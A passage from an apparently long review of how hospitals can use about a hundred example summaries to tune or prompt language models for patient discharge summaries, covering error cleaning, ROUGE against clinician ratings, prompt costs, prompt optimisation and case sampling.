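The error labels are somewhat uncertain. The two students first worked separately, then agreed on a final list. Of the 2.86 errors per summary on that list, both had found only 1.55 when working alone. One student had found about 71% of the listed errors and the other about 84%, so a hospital that has one person clean its examples would probably miss many errors.

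The researchers made three training sets from the 100 labelled pairs. *Original* is the doctors' text. *Cleaned* replaces each labelled error with a useful fact from the source, or deletes it where no fact fits. *Cleaned & Improved* also corrects typing mistakes and other artefacts, such as the blanks left by de-identification. Since the errors take up only about 7% of the text, *Original* and *Cleaned* are mostly identical, and any difference between models tuned on them comes from a small part of the training data. The researchers used *Cleaned & Improved* only for a separate round of ratings, so we can't tell from the error counts whether the extra corrections helped.

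### Results on twenty cases

The researchers trained one low-rank adapter for Llama 2 on the Original set and another on the Cleaned set. They also ran GPT-4 with five random Original examples in its prompt, with five random Cleaned examples, and with none. All five set-ups summarised the same 20 held-out cases, and the students labelled the 100 summaries in shuffled order so that they couldn't tell which model had written each one. The table gives averages per summary.

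| Model and examples | Unsupported statements | Omissions | Jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 Original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 Cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 Original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 Cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Llama 2 produced 40% fewer unsupported statements when tuned on Cleaned rather than Original summaries. The paper illustrates such errors with an invented case. A woman with heart failure and pneumonia also has slightly raised blood sugar, and her hospital course includes a suggestion to increase her metformin as an outpatient but gives no dose. The model tuned on Original summaries wrote: "You should also increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day." The model tuned on Cleaned summaries gave no dose and referred her to her primary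 care doctor. Both summaries also included an incorrect instruction to keep taking antibiotics at home. All the errors in the two summaries sound like reasonable advice, except for a stray "mild" before "pneumonia".

Cleaning hardly changed omissions, which makes sense because it removed unsupported claims and wasn't designed to restore what the doctors had left out. In the separate round, the students gave about half of the doctors' original summaries a score that means more than three key facts are missing, a result similar to Llama's. A model that learns how much to include from such summaries will include too little, even if every sentence is faithful.

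The rise in jargon has had less attention. It may be a side effect of the cleaning, since replacement facts came from the hospital course, which is written in doctors' language, but this is a guess. Hegselmann and colleagues describe the rise as not substantial, although it is slightly larger relative to the noise than the fall in unsupported statements.

For GPT-4, cleaned examples worked better than uncleaned ones, but no better than giving no examples at all. Five Original examples contain about 14 unsupported statements on average, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help. With no examples, GPT-4 also left out the fewest key facts and used the least jargon. The researchers noticed that even five examples made GPT-4 write slightly more like the doctors, which made these summaries worse because they were shorter and covered less.

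### How firm is the difference?

Hegselmann and colleagues call the effect on Llama 2 substantial. They give standard deviations of 2.39 and 1.99 for the two averages, but no confidence interval for the difference of 1.05. If one treats the two groups of 20 summaries as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2.39²/20 + 1.99²/20) ≈ 0.70

With a multiplier of 2.02 for samples of this size, the 95% interval is 1.05 ± 1.4, or roughly −0.4 to 2.5. The results are therefore compatible with cleaning that removes nearly every unsupported statement, has no effect, or slightly increases their number. A real benefit is still more likely, because the estimate is large and the mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The same calculation for GPT-4's fall from 0.70 to 0.40 gives an interval of about −0.2 to 0.8.

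The 20 summaries from the Original model contained 52 errors and those from the Cleaned model 31. This difference would be significant in a simple test on two independent counts, but the errors are clumped. Some cases attract several errors and others none, so the variance across summaries is more than twice what it would be if errors fell at random. The 20 summaries from the Original model therefore provide less information than 52 separate errors would.

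A paired analysis could be more precise. Both models summarised the same 20 patients, and a confusing hospital course is probably hard for both. Subtracting one model's count from the other's for each patient removes that shared difficulty. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the two sets of counts, which would have to be about 0.5 or higher for the interval to exclude zero.

The labelled summaries needed for this check are available to credentialed researchers as *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Version 1.0.1, from April 2025, specifies which lines belong to which model, and each line includes its source text. Matching the pairs would therefore take minutes, but nobody appears to have published the result.

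Pairing would not account for variation between training runs, and neither interval does. Each training set produced one tuned model, and a second run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, might give a different count.

### Why ROUGE picked a different winner

Hegselmann and colleagues also scored the models automatically, and added an older and much smaller model, the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), to this comparison. A hundred examples were too few to train LED at all, so they trained it on 80,140. LED scored highest, with a ROUGE-L of 29.9 on 100 test cases. Llama 2 70B, trained on a hundred examples, scored 26.2. GPT-4 scored lowest, with 22.0 when given five examples and 21.5 when given none.

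The students scored summaries of the 20 cases from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency with the source, plain language, fluency and coherence. GPT-4 was clearly ahead on all five, although LED had the best ROUGE scores. LED's summaries were rated about as good as the doctors' own. So were Llama 2's after tuning on the Cleaned & Improved set, except that they were more consistent with the source (a median of 4, against 3 for both LED and the doctors). The LED in these ratings was a separate version trained on 20,942 pairs from the short-source subset, but it also had the best ROUGE scores on that subset.

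Flaws in the reference summaries explain most of this. ROUGE measures overlap with what the doctor wrote, and these doctors left out key facts and added facts from elsewhere. Suppose the doctor's text ends with an appointment that the hospital course never mentions. A model trained on thousands of such endings will guess an appointment and gain overlap, while a model that stays with the source won't. Now suppose the source records a low sodium level and the doctor left it out. A model that tells the patient about it scores lower, because none of those words are in the reference. LED had 80,140 examples from which to learn to predict what a Boston doctor would write, including these omissions and additions.

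The gap must come mainly from the choice of facts and wording rather than from length. In this test, GPT-4 without examples wrote 166 words on average and LED wrote 77, while the references average 113. ROUGE penalises a summary for being too short as well as too long, and at those average lengths either model could score at most about 81 out of 100.

Two limits of the scoring soften the contrast. The students judged consistency by the same rules they had used for labelling, which treated the hospital course as the only truth. This unfairly lowers the doctors' score, because an appointment the doctor had really booked counts as unsupported even though it is useful to the patient. When LED imitates such a sentence, there is no booking behind it, so marking it as unsupported is fair. The students also agreed far better on consistency (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on fluency (0.43)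 or coherence (0.22), so the finer rankings of style deserve little weight.

The reversal creates a problem for any hospital testing whether more examples would help. If it measures progress by ROUGE against its own uncleaned summaries, the score can keep rising as the model gets better at copying their faults. A model tuned on cleaned examples would lose points for leaving out the statements removed in cleaning.

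### What the design leaves open

The experiment tested Llama 2 with only one training set size, so there is no learning curve, and a hundred summaries might be far more than the model needed or far too few.

It also did not include an untuned Llama 2, so we can't tell whether tuning on doctors' summaries made the model less faithful or whether it would have made 2.60 unsupported statements anyway. The doctors' rate was 2.86, on other cases from the same pool, which suggests that the model learned to make such statements from their summaries. The kinds of error match less well. Unsupported times made up 12% of the doctors' total, but only one of the model's 52 errors.

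Llama 2 was a base model, not the chat version, while GPT-4 already followed instructions. The gap between them therefore reflects the models' size and earlier training as well as the difference between tuning and prompting, so the table cannot show which method is better.

The short sources make the task easier than summarising a real discharge, where the relevant fact may be anywhere in the chart. They also make the doctors' summaries look less faithful than they were, as the researchers acknowledge, because a statement supported elsewhere in the note still counts as an error. With fuller sources, there would have been less to clean, and cleaning might have helped less.

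All the findings depend on two annotators, who had no formal protocol for omissions and jargon. The summaries were meant for patients, but no patients rated them. All the notes came from one American hospital.

Hegselmann and colleagues cite LIMA as a precedent for using so few examples, but they mistakenly say it aligned Llama 2 rather than the first LLaMA. The error does not affect the results.

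### The missing comparison, two years later

A newer study on the same task, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), adds a comparison with an untuned model. It used the same Boston data, with the hospital course as source and the discharge instructions as target, and clinicians labelled errors by the same protocol. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, produced 29 unsupported or contradicted statements with a prompt alone and 57 after tuning on clinician-written summaries.

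Tuning made the summaries more polished but less faithful to the source, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Fluency scores rose from 4.05 to 4.53 and coherence scores from 3.83 to 4.43, while scores for consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03. Relevance also fell slightly.

Seethakantha and colleagues don't state how many examples they tuned on or how many cases they tested. If they used the same 20 cases, their tuned model made 2.85 errors per summary, close to the 2.60 of Llama 2 tuned on uncleaned examples. But error counts from different annotators are hard to compare. GPT-5 made 36 errors in their study, four times the 9 that GPT-4 made in the earlier one, and the newer model is unlikely to be four times worse. GPT-5 also scored much higher than the untuned Llama for relevance, so it may have included more facts and had more chances to make errors.

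The labels show in more detail which errors changed. The table gives totals for 20 summaries from each Llama 2 model and an unstated number from each Llama 3.1 model.

| Type of error | Llama 2, tuned on Original | Llama 2, tuned on Cleaned | Llama 3.1, untuned | Llama 3.1, tuned on clinicians' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 16 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
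| Unsupported medication | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Contradiction of the source | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| All others | 22 | 17 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 52 | 31 | 29 | 57 |

In Llama 2, conditions and medications account for 17 of the 21 errors that disappeared with cleaning. In Llama 3.1, conditions, procedures and medications account for 23 of the 28 that appeared with tuning. Contradictions barely changed in either experiment. The counts are small, but they are consistent with the idea that a model learns from doctors' summaries to add diagnoses and drugs that the source doesn't mention. A contradiction is more often a misreading of something the source does mention, and only 15 of the doctors' 286 errors were contradictions, so a model had few to learn from.

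Together, the two studies raise the possibility that cleaning mostly repairs damage done by the tuning itself. If cleaning reduced the errors of the tuned Llama 3.1 in the same proportion as it did for Llama 2, the total would fall from 57 to about 34, still slightly more than the 29 it produced without tuning. This is only a rough estimate, because it mixes different models and annotators and relies on a ratio with a very wide margin of error. One experiment could settle the question by comparing three versions of a current instruction-tuned model: untuned, tuned on the original summaries and tuned on the cleaned ones. Nobody seems to have run that experiment or repeated the original comparison.

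### Could a program do the cleaning?

Most later work with the released labels has focused on detecting errors. Hegselmann and colleagues tried this first, since an automatic detector could clean training data without students. Their best GPT-4 prompt found 21% of the labelled errors in the doctors' summaries, and only 20% of what it flagged was an error, even with credit for partial overlaps. About 8% of what was flagged by a method that compared medical terms in the summary and the source was an error.

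Xiao and colleagues got better results by training a classifier on the labels. They ran each summary through a language model twice, with and without the hospital course, and recorded how the model's internal signals changed at each token. A token supported by the hospital course should be easier to predict when the model can see it. On the doctors' summaries, the best version scored 0.55 for average precision across all thresholds, compared with about 0.07 for random flagging. On the generated summaries it scored 0.29, compared with about 0.02 for random flagging. The 0.29 may be too high, because the 100 generated summaries come from 20 hospital courses and the researchers split the data by summary, so the same hospital course can appear in both training and testing.

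*MedHal* (2025) used the generated summaries as one of three human-labelled test sets for hallucination detectors trained on synthetic data. Neither *MedHal* nor *Reverse Probing* tested whether detectors are accurate enough to clean a tuning set. At their accuracy so far, detectors could help a human reader find suspicious passages but could not replace the reader.

### Was a hundred "sufficient"?

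In their discussion, Hegselmann and colleagues write that 100 human-curated training examples "were sufficient". The sentence before it describes earlier work that reduced unsupported statements by automatically revising 45,000 training examples. In that context, they are claiming that a newer model reduces the effort required, so that people can do by hand what previously took a program and a much larger dataset. The results suggest this but, given the interval around the 1.05, don't prove it.

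The results do not show that a hundred examples are enough for good summaries. After cleaning, the average summary still contained more than one unsupported statement and lacked almost four key facts, in fewer than a hundred words written for a patient who had just left hospital. GPT-4 did better with no examples. Per summary, it made 1.1 fewer unsupported statements than Llama 2 tuned on the cleaned examples (interval about 0.1 to 2.1, by the same unpaired method) and 2.9 fewer omissions (about 2.2 to 3.6). The gap in omissions is the most secure difference among these comparisons, and cleaning the examples did not narrow it.

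## Choosing between prompting and tuning

GPT-4 gets good results without examples, so a hospital with a hundred good summaries may not need to tune a model. It could instead prompt a model with instructions alone, or include a few of the summaries, or most of them, as examples. The summaries are useful in every case, since even a hospital that only writes instructions needs cases to test them on.

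### The 2023 comparison

Van Veen and colleagues compared prompting with tuning across eight models and six datasets of radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and consultations. Six of the models were open, with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They built each prompt by adding the training sources most similar to the new case, along with their summaries. They started with one example and kept doubling the number until the prompt no longer fitted in the context window. They tuned the open models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory.

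Adding one example to the prompt almost always raised scores considerably on MEDCON, which measures how well the medical concepts in a summary match those in the reference. On chest X-ray reports, tuning beat a single example for the better open models. But with enough examples in the prompt, most models overtook even FLAN-T5, the best tuned model. GPT-4 with as many examples as would fit did best overall.

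We can infer little from these results about a set of a hundred examples. After setting aside test and validation cases, the researchers had about 2,900 chest X-ray reports and 700 patient questions for tuning, and they chose prompt examples from similarly large pools. They note that prompting can work with a few examples while tuning typically needs hundreds or thousands, but they didn't vary the size of the tuning set. Only the consultation data had fewer than a hundred examples, with 26 left to choose from after they set aside the test cases.

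Prompting did not always beat tuning, either. On CT and MRI reports, an earlier tuned system built by some of the same researchers scored 38.7 on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4 with examples in the prompt scored 34.5. On chest X-ray reports from the same hospital, GPT-4 scored higher, 53.8 to 44.5.

Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts, without knowing which was which. Five radiologists each read 100 pairs of radiology summaries, and five hospital doctors each read 100 pairs for patient questions and 100 for progress notes. They judged completeness, correctness and conciseness, and across the three they rated the summaries equal in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-4's in 36% and the expert's in 19%. GPT-4 invented information in 5% of summaries against the experts' 12%, misread ambiguous text in 6% against 9%, and got facts from the source text wrong in 2% against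 4%.

The study made a strong case for prompting in 2023, but GPT-4 always had examples in its prompt, so the physicians' ratings don't measure how much the examples helped. The summaries were also short, averaging 15 to 47 tokens depending on the task, and none was a discharge letter.

### Twenty thousand examples against one

Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, tested models on writing the whole discharge summary from the notes of the stay. They tuned two small instruction-tuned models with QLoRA on 20,357 admissions, and gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example each. The table shows ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, on 982 test cases.

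| Model | What was added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tuning on 20,357 admissions | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Tuning on 20,357 admissions | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | One example in the prompt | 21.0 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One example in the prompt | 23.3 | 30.9 |

The study put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so it does not show that one example is worth more than 20,000. The tuned models got a short instruction to summarise in the style of a discharge summary, while the larger models got a full list of headings. Rodrigues and Lopes also say they did not work thoroughly on the training settings. The doctors' summaries were on average as long as the notes, so they must have contained a good deal that no model could have found in the notes.

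One example seems to have taught Gemini more about how this hospital fills in its forms than about what to include. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 11.0 to 43.4 on "Service", a short field naming the hospital service, but only from 11.5 to 14.6 on the brief hospital course, where the model has to select what mattered during the stay.

The example may also have done some harm. Gemini's score on SummaC, an automatic check of whether the source supports the summary, fell from 64.9 to 57.1, although GPT-4's rose slightly. A clinician who read the summaries of three admissions found invented details, including advice to follow a low-residue diet. Gemini was more prone to this, and the researchers suspect that facts from the example patient had leaked into the new summary. The same clinician gave the tuned Mistral mostly 2s out of 5 and the untuned version mostly 1s, so tuning may have helped more than ROUGE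 shows, but three admissions are too few to tell.

### What current models do without examples

Examples have become less necessary for strong models. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) uses test records from 1,268 invented patients, so the researchers know which findings each summary should contain. They tried four kinds of prompt, one of which included worked examples, on three models, and then used the best kind for each task on all ten models in the study. Plain instructions worked best for summaries written for a particular specialty, and a structured prompt based on standard medical vocabularies worked best for summaries of the whole patient. Worked examples worked best only on a different task, interpreting vaguely worded scan requests.

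The summaries were not necessarily complete. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.55 out of 1 on whole-patient summaries and 0.68 on specialty summaries. Both scores rise when a summary includes relevant findings and fall when it includes others. Park and colleagues report that even the best model missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings in a chart. But seven physicians who wrote whole-patient summaries for 13 of the patients averaged only 0.05, so the scoring clearly favours long lists of findings over the short summaries that doctors write. A hospital's own examples could teach a model how much to leave out, but the model would then score lower on this test.

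An older paper, *ConTextual* (2025), reports that prompts with several examples consistently beat those with one or none on clinical summarisation, but in its own table they have the best result on only three of six scores.

Small models still have more to gain from tuning, although the evidence so far comes from thousands of examples. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) had three open models of 4 to 8 billion weights each write hospital courses from instructions alone. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written, and the researchers trained a low-rank adapter for each model on about 5,100 of the edited drafts. MEDCON scores, here on a scale of 0 to 1, rose by 0.07 to 0.13.

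The tuned models also became less faithful to the notes. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When Jeong and colleagues removed edits that the notes didn't support and trained again, the models kept much of the gain and lost little or no faithfulness. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they judged the untuned models' summaries better supported than those from models tuned on the unfiltered edits. After filtering, the tuned models did as well as the untuned ones or better in nine.

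Part of the gain probably came from longer summaries. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before tuning and 220 after tuning on the filtered edits, and a prompt that asked for more detail might have achieved some of that increase without tuning.

Current instruction-tuned models can write a discharge letter with prescribed headings and lengths without examples. The remaining use for a hundred examples is to show the model what a particular hospital wants in its summaries. Nobody appears to have tested a leading 2026 model on one hospital's summaries both with no examples and with a hundred, so we don't know how much the examples would help.

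Clinicians may also distrust some summaries even when the average scores are good. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of those from a tool built into the hospital's record system. They rejected 3.1% of the tool's summaries. A hospital could start by reading its own rejected summaries to see whether an instruction in the prompt could fix the problem.

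### The price of examples in the prompt

At the average lengths given earlier, a hospital course and its discharge instructions together take 1,004 tokens. Including five such pairs as examples in the prompt adds about 5,000 tokens to every request, and including a hundred adds about 100,000.

Rodrigues and Lopes list prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $10 and $30 for the version of GPT-4 they used. At those prices, generating 10,000 discharge instructions would cost as follows, excluding the few tokens of instructions in the prompt.

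| Examples in the prompt | Tokens added per request | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $20 | $130 |
| 5 | 5,020 | $95 | $630 |
| 100 | 100,400 | $1,530 | $10,170 |

Both models and their prices are out of date, but the ratios hold for any model priced by the token in similar proportions. Including a hundred examples in the prompt makes each summary more than 75 times as expensive. Even the highest figure is only about a dollar per patient, which is small compared with the cost of a few minutes of a doctor's time. Many providers also charge less for text that is identical at the start of every prompt.

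Longer sources are a bigger obstacle. A hundred pairs for Aali and colleagues' task, writing the hospital course from the rest of the discharge note, take about 283,000 tokens. With full notes as sources, they take about 450,000, which exceeds the 400,000-token limit Kahl and colleagues give for GPT-5.1.

The search method that Van Veen and colleagues used avoids most of this. A hospital can keep all hundred examples in a file and have a program pick the five most similar to each new patient. The hospital then pays to process only five examples per request, and the single example of liver failure is included when a new patient has liver failure. However, the examples change with each request, so the hospital loses most of the discount for repeated text. Facts copied from an example into the summary may also be harder to spot, because details from a very similar patient will look plausible.

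An adapter uses the examples only during training. Five passes over a hundred pairs process about as many tokens as five requests with all hundred pairs in the prompt. After that, the examples add nothing to the cost of a summary, but the hospital pays for hardware instead. On Rodrigues and Lopes's single graphics card, which had 24 gigabytes of memory, the tuned Mistral took more than eight hours to write 982 summaries, or about half a minute each.

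### Privacy, house style and upkeep

Privacy mainly affects where a model runs, although people often give it as the reason to tune a small one. A hospital can prompt an open model on its own machines without tuning it, and may also be able to use a closed model in a protected setting. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system at Imperial College Healthcare, a trust of five London hospitals, that used GPT-4 inside the trust's secure data environment. The team built its template prompts with 43 cases and kept 9 for testing, which is about half of a hundred-example set, and did no tuning.

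Including examples in the prompt creates a privacy risk, because every request then contains other patients' records. A hospital should de-identify those records as carefully as it would for training. Tuning an adapter instead doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a tuned model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text.

For house style, a written rule is often the quickest method. A rule such as "Use this heading only after surgery" is hard for a model to learn from a few surgical cases but takes one line in a prompt. Precise rules also seem to work better than vague ones. Van Veen and colleagues asked for questions of "15 words or less" and for lists of three to seven problems, and physicians found GPT-4's versions more concise than those written by experts. For radiology, they asked only for "minimal text", and GPT-4 had no such advantage. Examples are useful when staff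 recognise the right style but can't describe it.

Adapters need the most upkeep. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so a new model means training and testing again, and Rodrigues and Lopes warn that models can become obsolete within a year. A hospital can move a prompt to a new model in minutes, but the prompt may not work as well there. In *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?* (Yao, Jaafar and colleagues, 2023), prompts revised by people without medical training raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 on clinical notes from 23.5 to 25.8 but lowered GPT-4's from 25.0 to 23.9. Whichever method it chose, a hospital can reuse the hundred examples to test each new model.

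### Letting a program write the prompt

A hospital can also use its examples to improve the instructions automatically. This is called *prompt optimisation*, and it leaves the model's weights alone.

Yao and colleagues did this for notes based on conversations between doctors and patients. They took five examples from each of 14 sections of the note, 70 in all, and developed a separate prompt for each section. One round has four steps:

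1. A model summarises the conversations using the current prompt.
2. A second model sees the results beside the reference summaries and writes down what is wrong with the prompt.
3. The second model rewrites the prompt to fix those faults.
4. The first model tries again with the new prompt, and the round repeats.

When GPT-4 both rewrote the prompt and wrote the summaries, ROUGE-1 rose from 25.0 with the generic prompt to 30.0, and a score for matching medical concepts rose from 33.1 to 35.3. A physician's revision of the prompt scored 24.1 on ROUGE-1, slightly worse than the generic prompt. ROUGE-1 fell to 23.2 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompt for GPT-4, so the method depends on having a capable model do the rewriting.

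The physician then edited the optimised prompts, partly to remove repetitive instructions such as writing "None" wherever information was missing. ROUGE-1 fell slightly, to 28.8, but in a comparison of 100 summaries, the physician preferred those from the edited prompts 75% of the time and those from the unedited ones 22%. The margin is less impressive because the physician was judging the results of their own edits. The editing does show an advantage of prompting over tuning, though, because a doctor can read a prompt and delete a bad line. If the reference summaries often mention appointments that aren't in the source, an optimiser may add "state the follow-up appointment" to the prompt, where a reader can catch it. Tuning an adapter would spread the same tendency across millions of weights, which a doctor can't read.

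Newer methods search more widely, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two of them. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. GEPA uses a model to revise the current instructions based on recent failures and comments on those failures, then keeps the revisions that do well on held-out cases. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) applied GEPA to finding mistakes in notes, keeping any prompt that did best on at least one validation case. This preserves a variety of approaches and helps prevent overfitting.

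Unlike finding a mistake in a note, summarising has no single right answer, so prompt optimisation needs another way to score the output. Using ROUGE against uncleaned references would again reward copying their faults. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used a model as the grader when optimising prompts for consultation templates, with penalties for missing key elements and for wordiness. The optimisation used 20 templates as training examples. It produced a different prompt for each model, so a hospital that optimises its prompt should expect to repeat the process when it changes models.

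A hundred examples may not be enough for the more ambitious automatic prompt optimisers. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people labelling data, found that automatic optimisers did little to improve accuracy, possibly because there were too few correct labels to learn from. It cites advice to use MIPRO with about 300 examples or more and, with around ten, a simpler method that only selects examples. A hundred falls between the two, and some of those must be kept out of the search to test the final prompt.

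### Which to try first

Instructions alone cost the least and give the baseline that any other method has to beat, so every row below applies to a hospital that has already tried them.

| Situation | Next step | Use of the hundred examples |
|---|---|---|
| A strong model in an approved setting already does well | Keep the instructions and refine them by hand | Testing |
| Staff know the house style when they see it but can't describe it | Add about five examples, chosen by similarity to each patient | Most as a pool, the rest for testing |
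| Sources are short, as in radiology, and five examples don't cover the range | Put many examples in the prompt | Most in the prompt, the rest for testing |
| Results vary between sections, and clinicians trust the score used to compare prompts | Optimise the prompt, then have a clinician edit it | Split between search, validation and testing |
| Only a small local model is allowed, and prompting it falls short | Train an adapter on cleaned examples and compare it with the untuned model | Most for training, the rest for testing |

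## Selecting, writing and cleaning the examples

Whether a hospital puts its hundred examples in a prompt or trains an adapter on them, the model will copy their faults along with their style. Making a good set takes six steps:

1. Fix the format of the summary and the rules for what goes in it.
2. Sample the source records.
3. Write the reference summaries, or edit existing ones.
4. Check every statement against the source.
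5. Have a second clinician review the result.
6. Set aside some cases for validation, which means choosing settings, and others for the final test.

### What a faulty reference summary teaches

The model learns to guess at facts when reference summaries include facts that aren't in the source, and it learns to omit stopped drugs when the summaries omit them. In the hundred-summary experiment, cleaning seemed to reduce the guessing but did not reduce omissions.

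Clinicians' summaries contain unsupported statements partly because the writers drew on information missing from the available records. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) studied the hospital courses of 100 patients from a database that holds intensive care notes and some test reports. The doctors who wrote them had also seen notes from other wards and outpatient clinics, and had talked to the patient and the care team.

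Clinicians' text is also harder to check than a model's. Three physicians judged whether the notes supported each statement. On statements broken down to single facts, they agreed 88.5% of the time for model-written summaries and 73.3% for clinician-written ones. They couldn't judge about a fifth of the clinicians' sentences, mostly because these were fragments or too vague. Someone has to rewrite such sentences before anyone can check them against the source.

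### Writing the rules first

If a dozen doctors write a hundred summaries without written rules, the model will learn a mixture of their habits. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), two emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul avoided this by agreeing on six components for each note: medical history, reason for the visit, tests ordered, test results, specialist consultations and future plans. They then found the parts of the record that reliably contained each component and gave the model only those. The diagnosis stays in a separate field, and a program adds standard advice for patients afterwards, so the model doesn't have to learn to write either.

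A hospital can also write the model's instruction by identifying what recurs in its existing notes. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) did this with discharge instructions from the Boston database, where the recurring elements were a greeting, the reason for admission, treatments, medication changes with doses, follow-up and warning signs. The resulting 587-word instruction was tried on 100 summaries and changed slightly, and its wording was fixed before tuning.

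The rules should also settle the points on which careful people differ, such as whether the summary may include general advice, whether it must list every stopped drug, and what it should say when the record is incomplete or inconsistent. If a dose is missing, for example, one fixed phrase is easier for the model to learn than five doctors' different ways of handling the gap.

### Choosing the cases

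A random sample of cases can miss some features entirely. If a share p of cases has a feature, such as liver failure, the chance that none of n random examples has it is (1 − p)^n.

| Share of cases with the feature | Chance that 100 examples include none | Chance that 70 include none | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 49% | 299 |
| 3% | 5% | 12% | 99 |
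| 5% | 0.6% | 3% | 59 |

The column for 70 examples applies to a hospital that keeps 30 of its hundred for validation and testing. Most hospitals will care about more than one feature. With ten unrelated features, each found in 3% of cases, there is a 39% chance that a hundred random examples lack at least one of them. One example of a feature may not be enough to learn from, and even when 5% of cases have the feature, a hundred random examples will include fewer than five of them 44% of the time.

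In stratified sampling, the hospital divides its archive into groups and takes a set number of records from each. If it reserves four places for liver failure, the chance of having no such case falls from 37% to zero. But it has to be able to find each group without reading every record. It can find some groups by diagnosis code, ward or length of stay, but no code marks records that contradict themselves. Clinicians would have to search for those records or make them, for example by adding a conflicting drug list to a real record and writing a reference summary that flags the conflict.

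Adding extra examples of rare conditions makes the set less realistic. If a condition affects 1% of patients but gets four of the hundred examples, it looks four times as common as it is. Ten such conditions would take up 40 examples while accounting for about a tenth of patients, leaving 60 for ordinary cases. A model tuned on that set might mention rare conditions too readily, or flag conflicts that aren't there.

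Most teams have used judgement as well as sampling to choose examples. Song and colleagues drew 2,028 cases spread evenly over a year, and the two physicians picked 592 of them for tuning. Spreading cases over the year keeps winter infections from dominating the set but does little to ensure that rare conditions are included. The clinical team in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* chose its 52 cases for variety in specialty, reason for admission, complexity, length of stay and patients' backgrounds. Varied prompts also gave better results in LIMA's tests, though those were for general chat.

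The Seoul physicians preferred common presentations and complete records. This makes the reference summaries easier to write, but a model tuned only on complete records has no example of how to summarise one with a missing allergy list. I would rather a hospital kept some incomplete records in the set, with reference summaries that handle the gaps properly.

Templated text wastes places in a set of about a hundred examples, because a model learns hardly more from twenty copies of the same post-operative leaflet than from one. Hegselmann and colleagues plotted discharge instructions by similarity and found tight clusters of stock text, many from a single specialty.

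### Doctors' own summaries as targets

Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, so writing a hundred from scratch would take 25 to 50 hours. The fastest alternative is to use summaries doctors have already written.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions* used 28,673 such texts. The researchers tuned Mistral-NeMo-Instruct, a model with 12 billion weights, twice on the same pairs of discharge summaries and doctor-written instructions. One version was tuned with a 21-word prompt in every example and the other with the 587-word prompt, and each was tested with the same prompt it was tuned on. Two consultant physicians rated the output for 40 cases, 20 each, without knowing which version had produced it.

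| Instruction | Safe | Safe after minor changes | Not safe | ROUGE-L on 3,621 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 words | 3 | 3 | 34 | 8.6 |
| 587 words | 16 | 22 | 2 | 26.5 |

The longer instruction may not explain the whole difference, because something probably went wrong with the 21-word version. All its outputs contained formatting symbols that never appear in the doctors' texts, which is odd after nearly 29,000 examples. Its ROUGE-L is also below the 12.8 that a much smaller untuned model, Llama-3.2-3B, got from a basic prompt on 200 cases. The better version's scores have a problem too, because its ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, is higher than its ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. That is almost impossible in ordinary text. The safety ratings also required explicit warning signs, and only the longer instruction included that requirement.

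The better version was tuned on tens of thousands of unedited targets, with detailed instructions. In the safety ratings, physicians would have passed its text unchanged in only 16 of 40 cases. One text told a patient with dizziness to take Valium, which the doctor's version didn't mention. The researchers checked the output for errors against the doctor's text rather than the source, so it isn't clear whether the model invented the drug or found it in the notes.

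### Model-written targets

In *Clinical Assessment of Fine-Tuned Open-Source LLMs in Cardiology*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 4,658 real records short enough for their set-up, which they considered too few. They used an OpenAI model to write about 50,000 synthetic records based on samples of the real ones, each with progress notes and a discharge summary. They then trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, and kept the 12,661 synthetic records that it classified as real.

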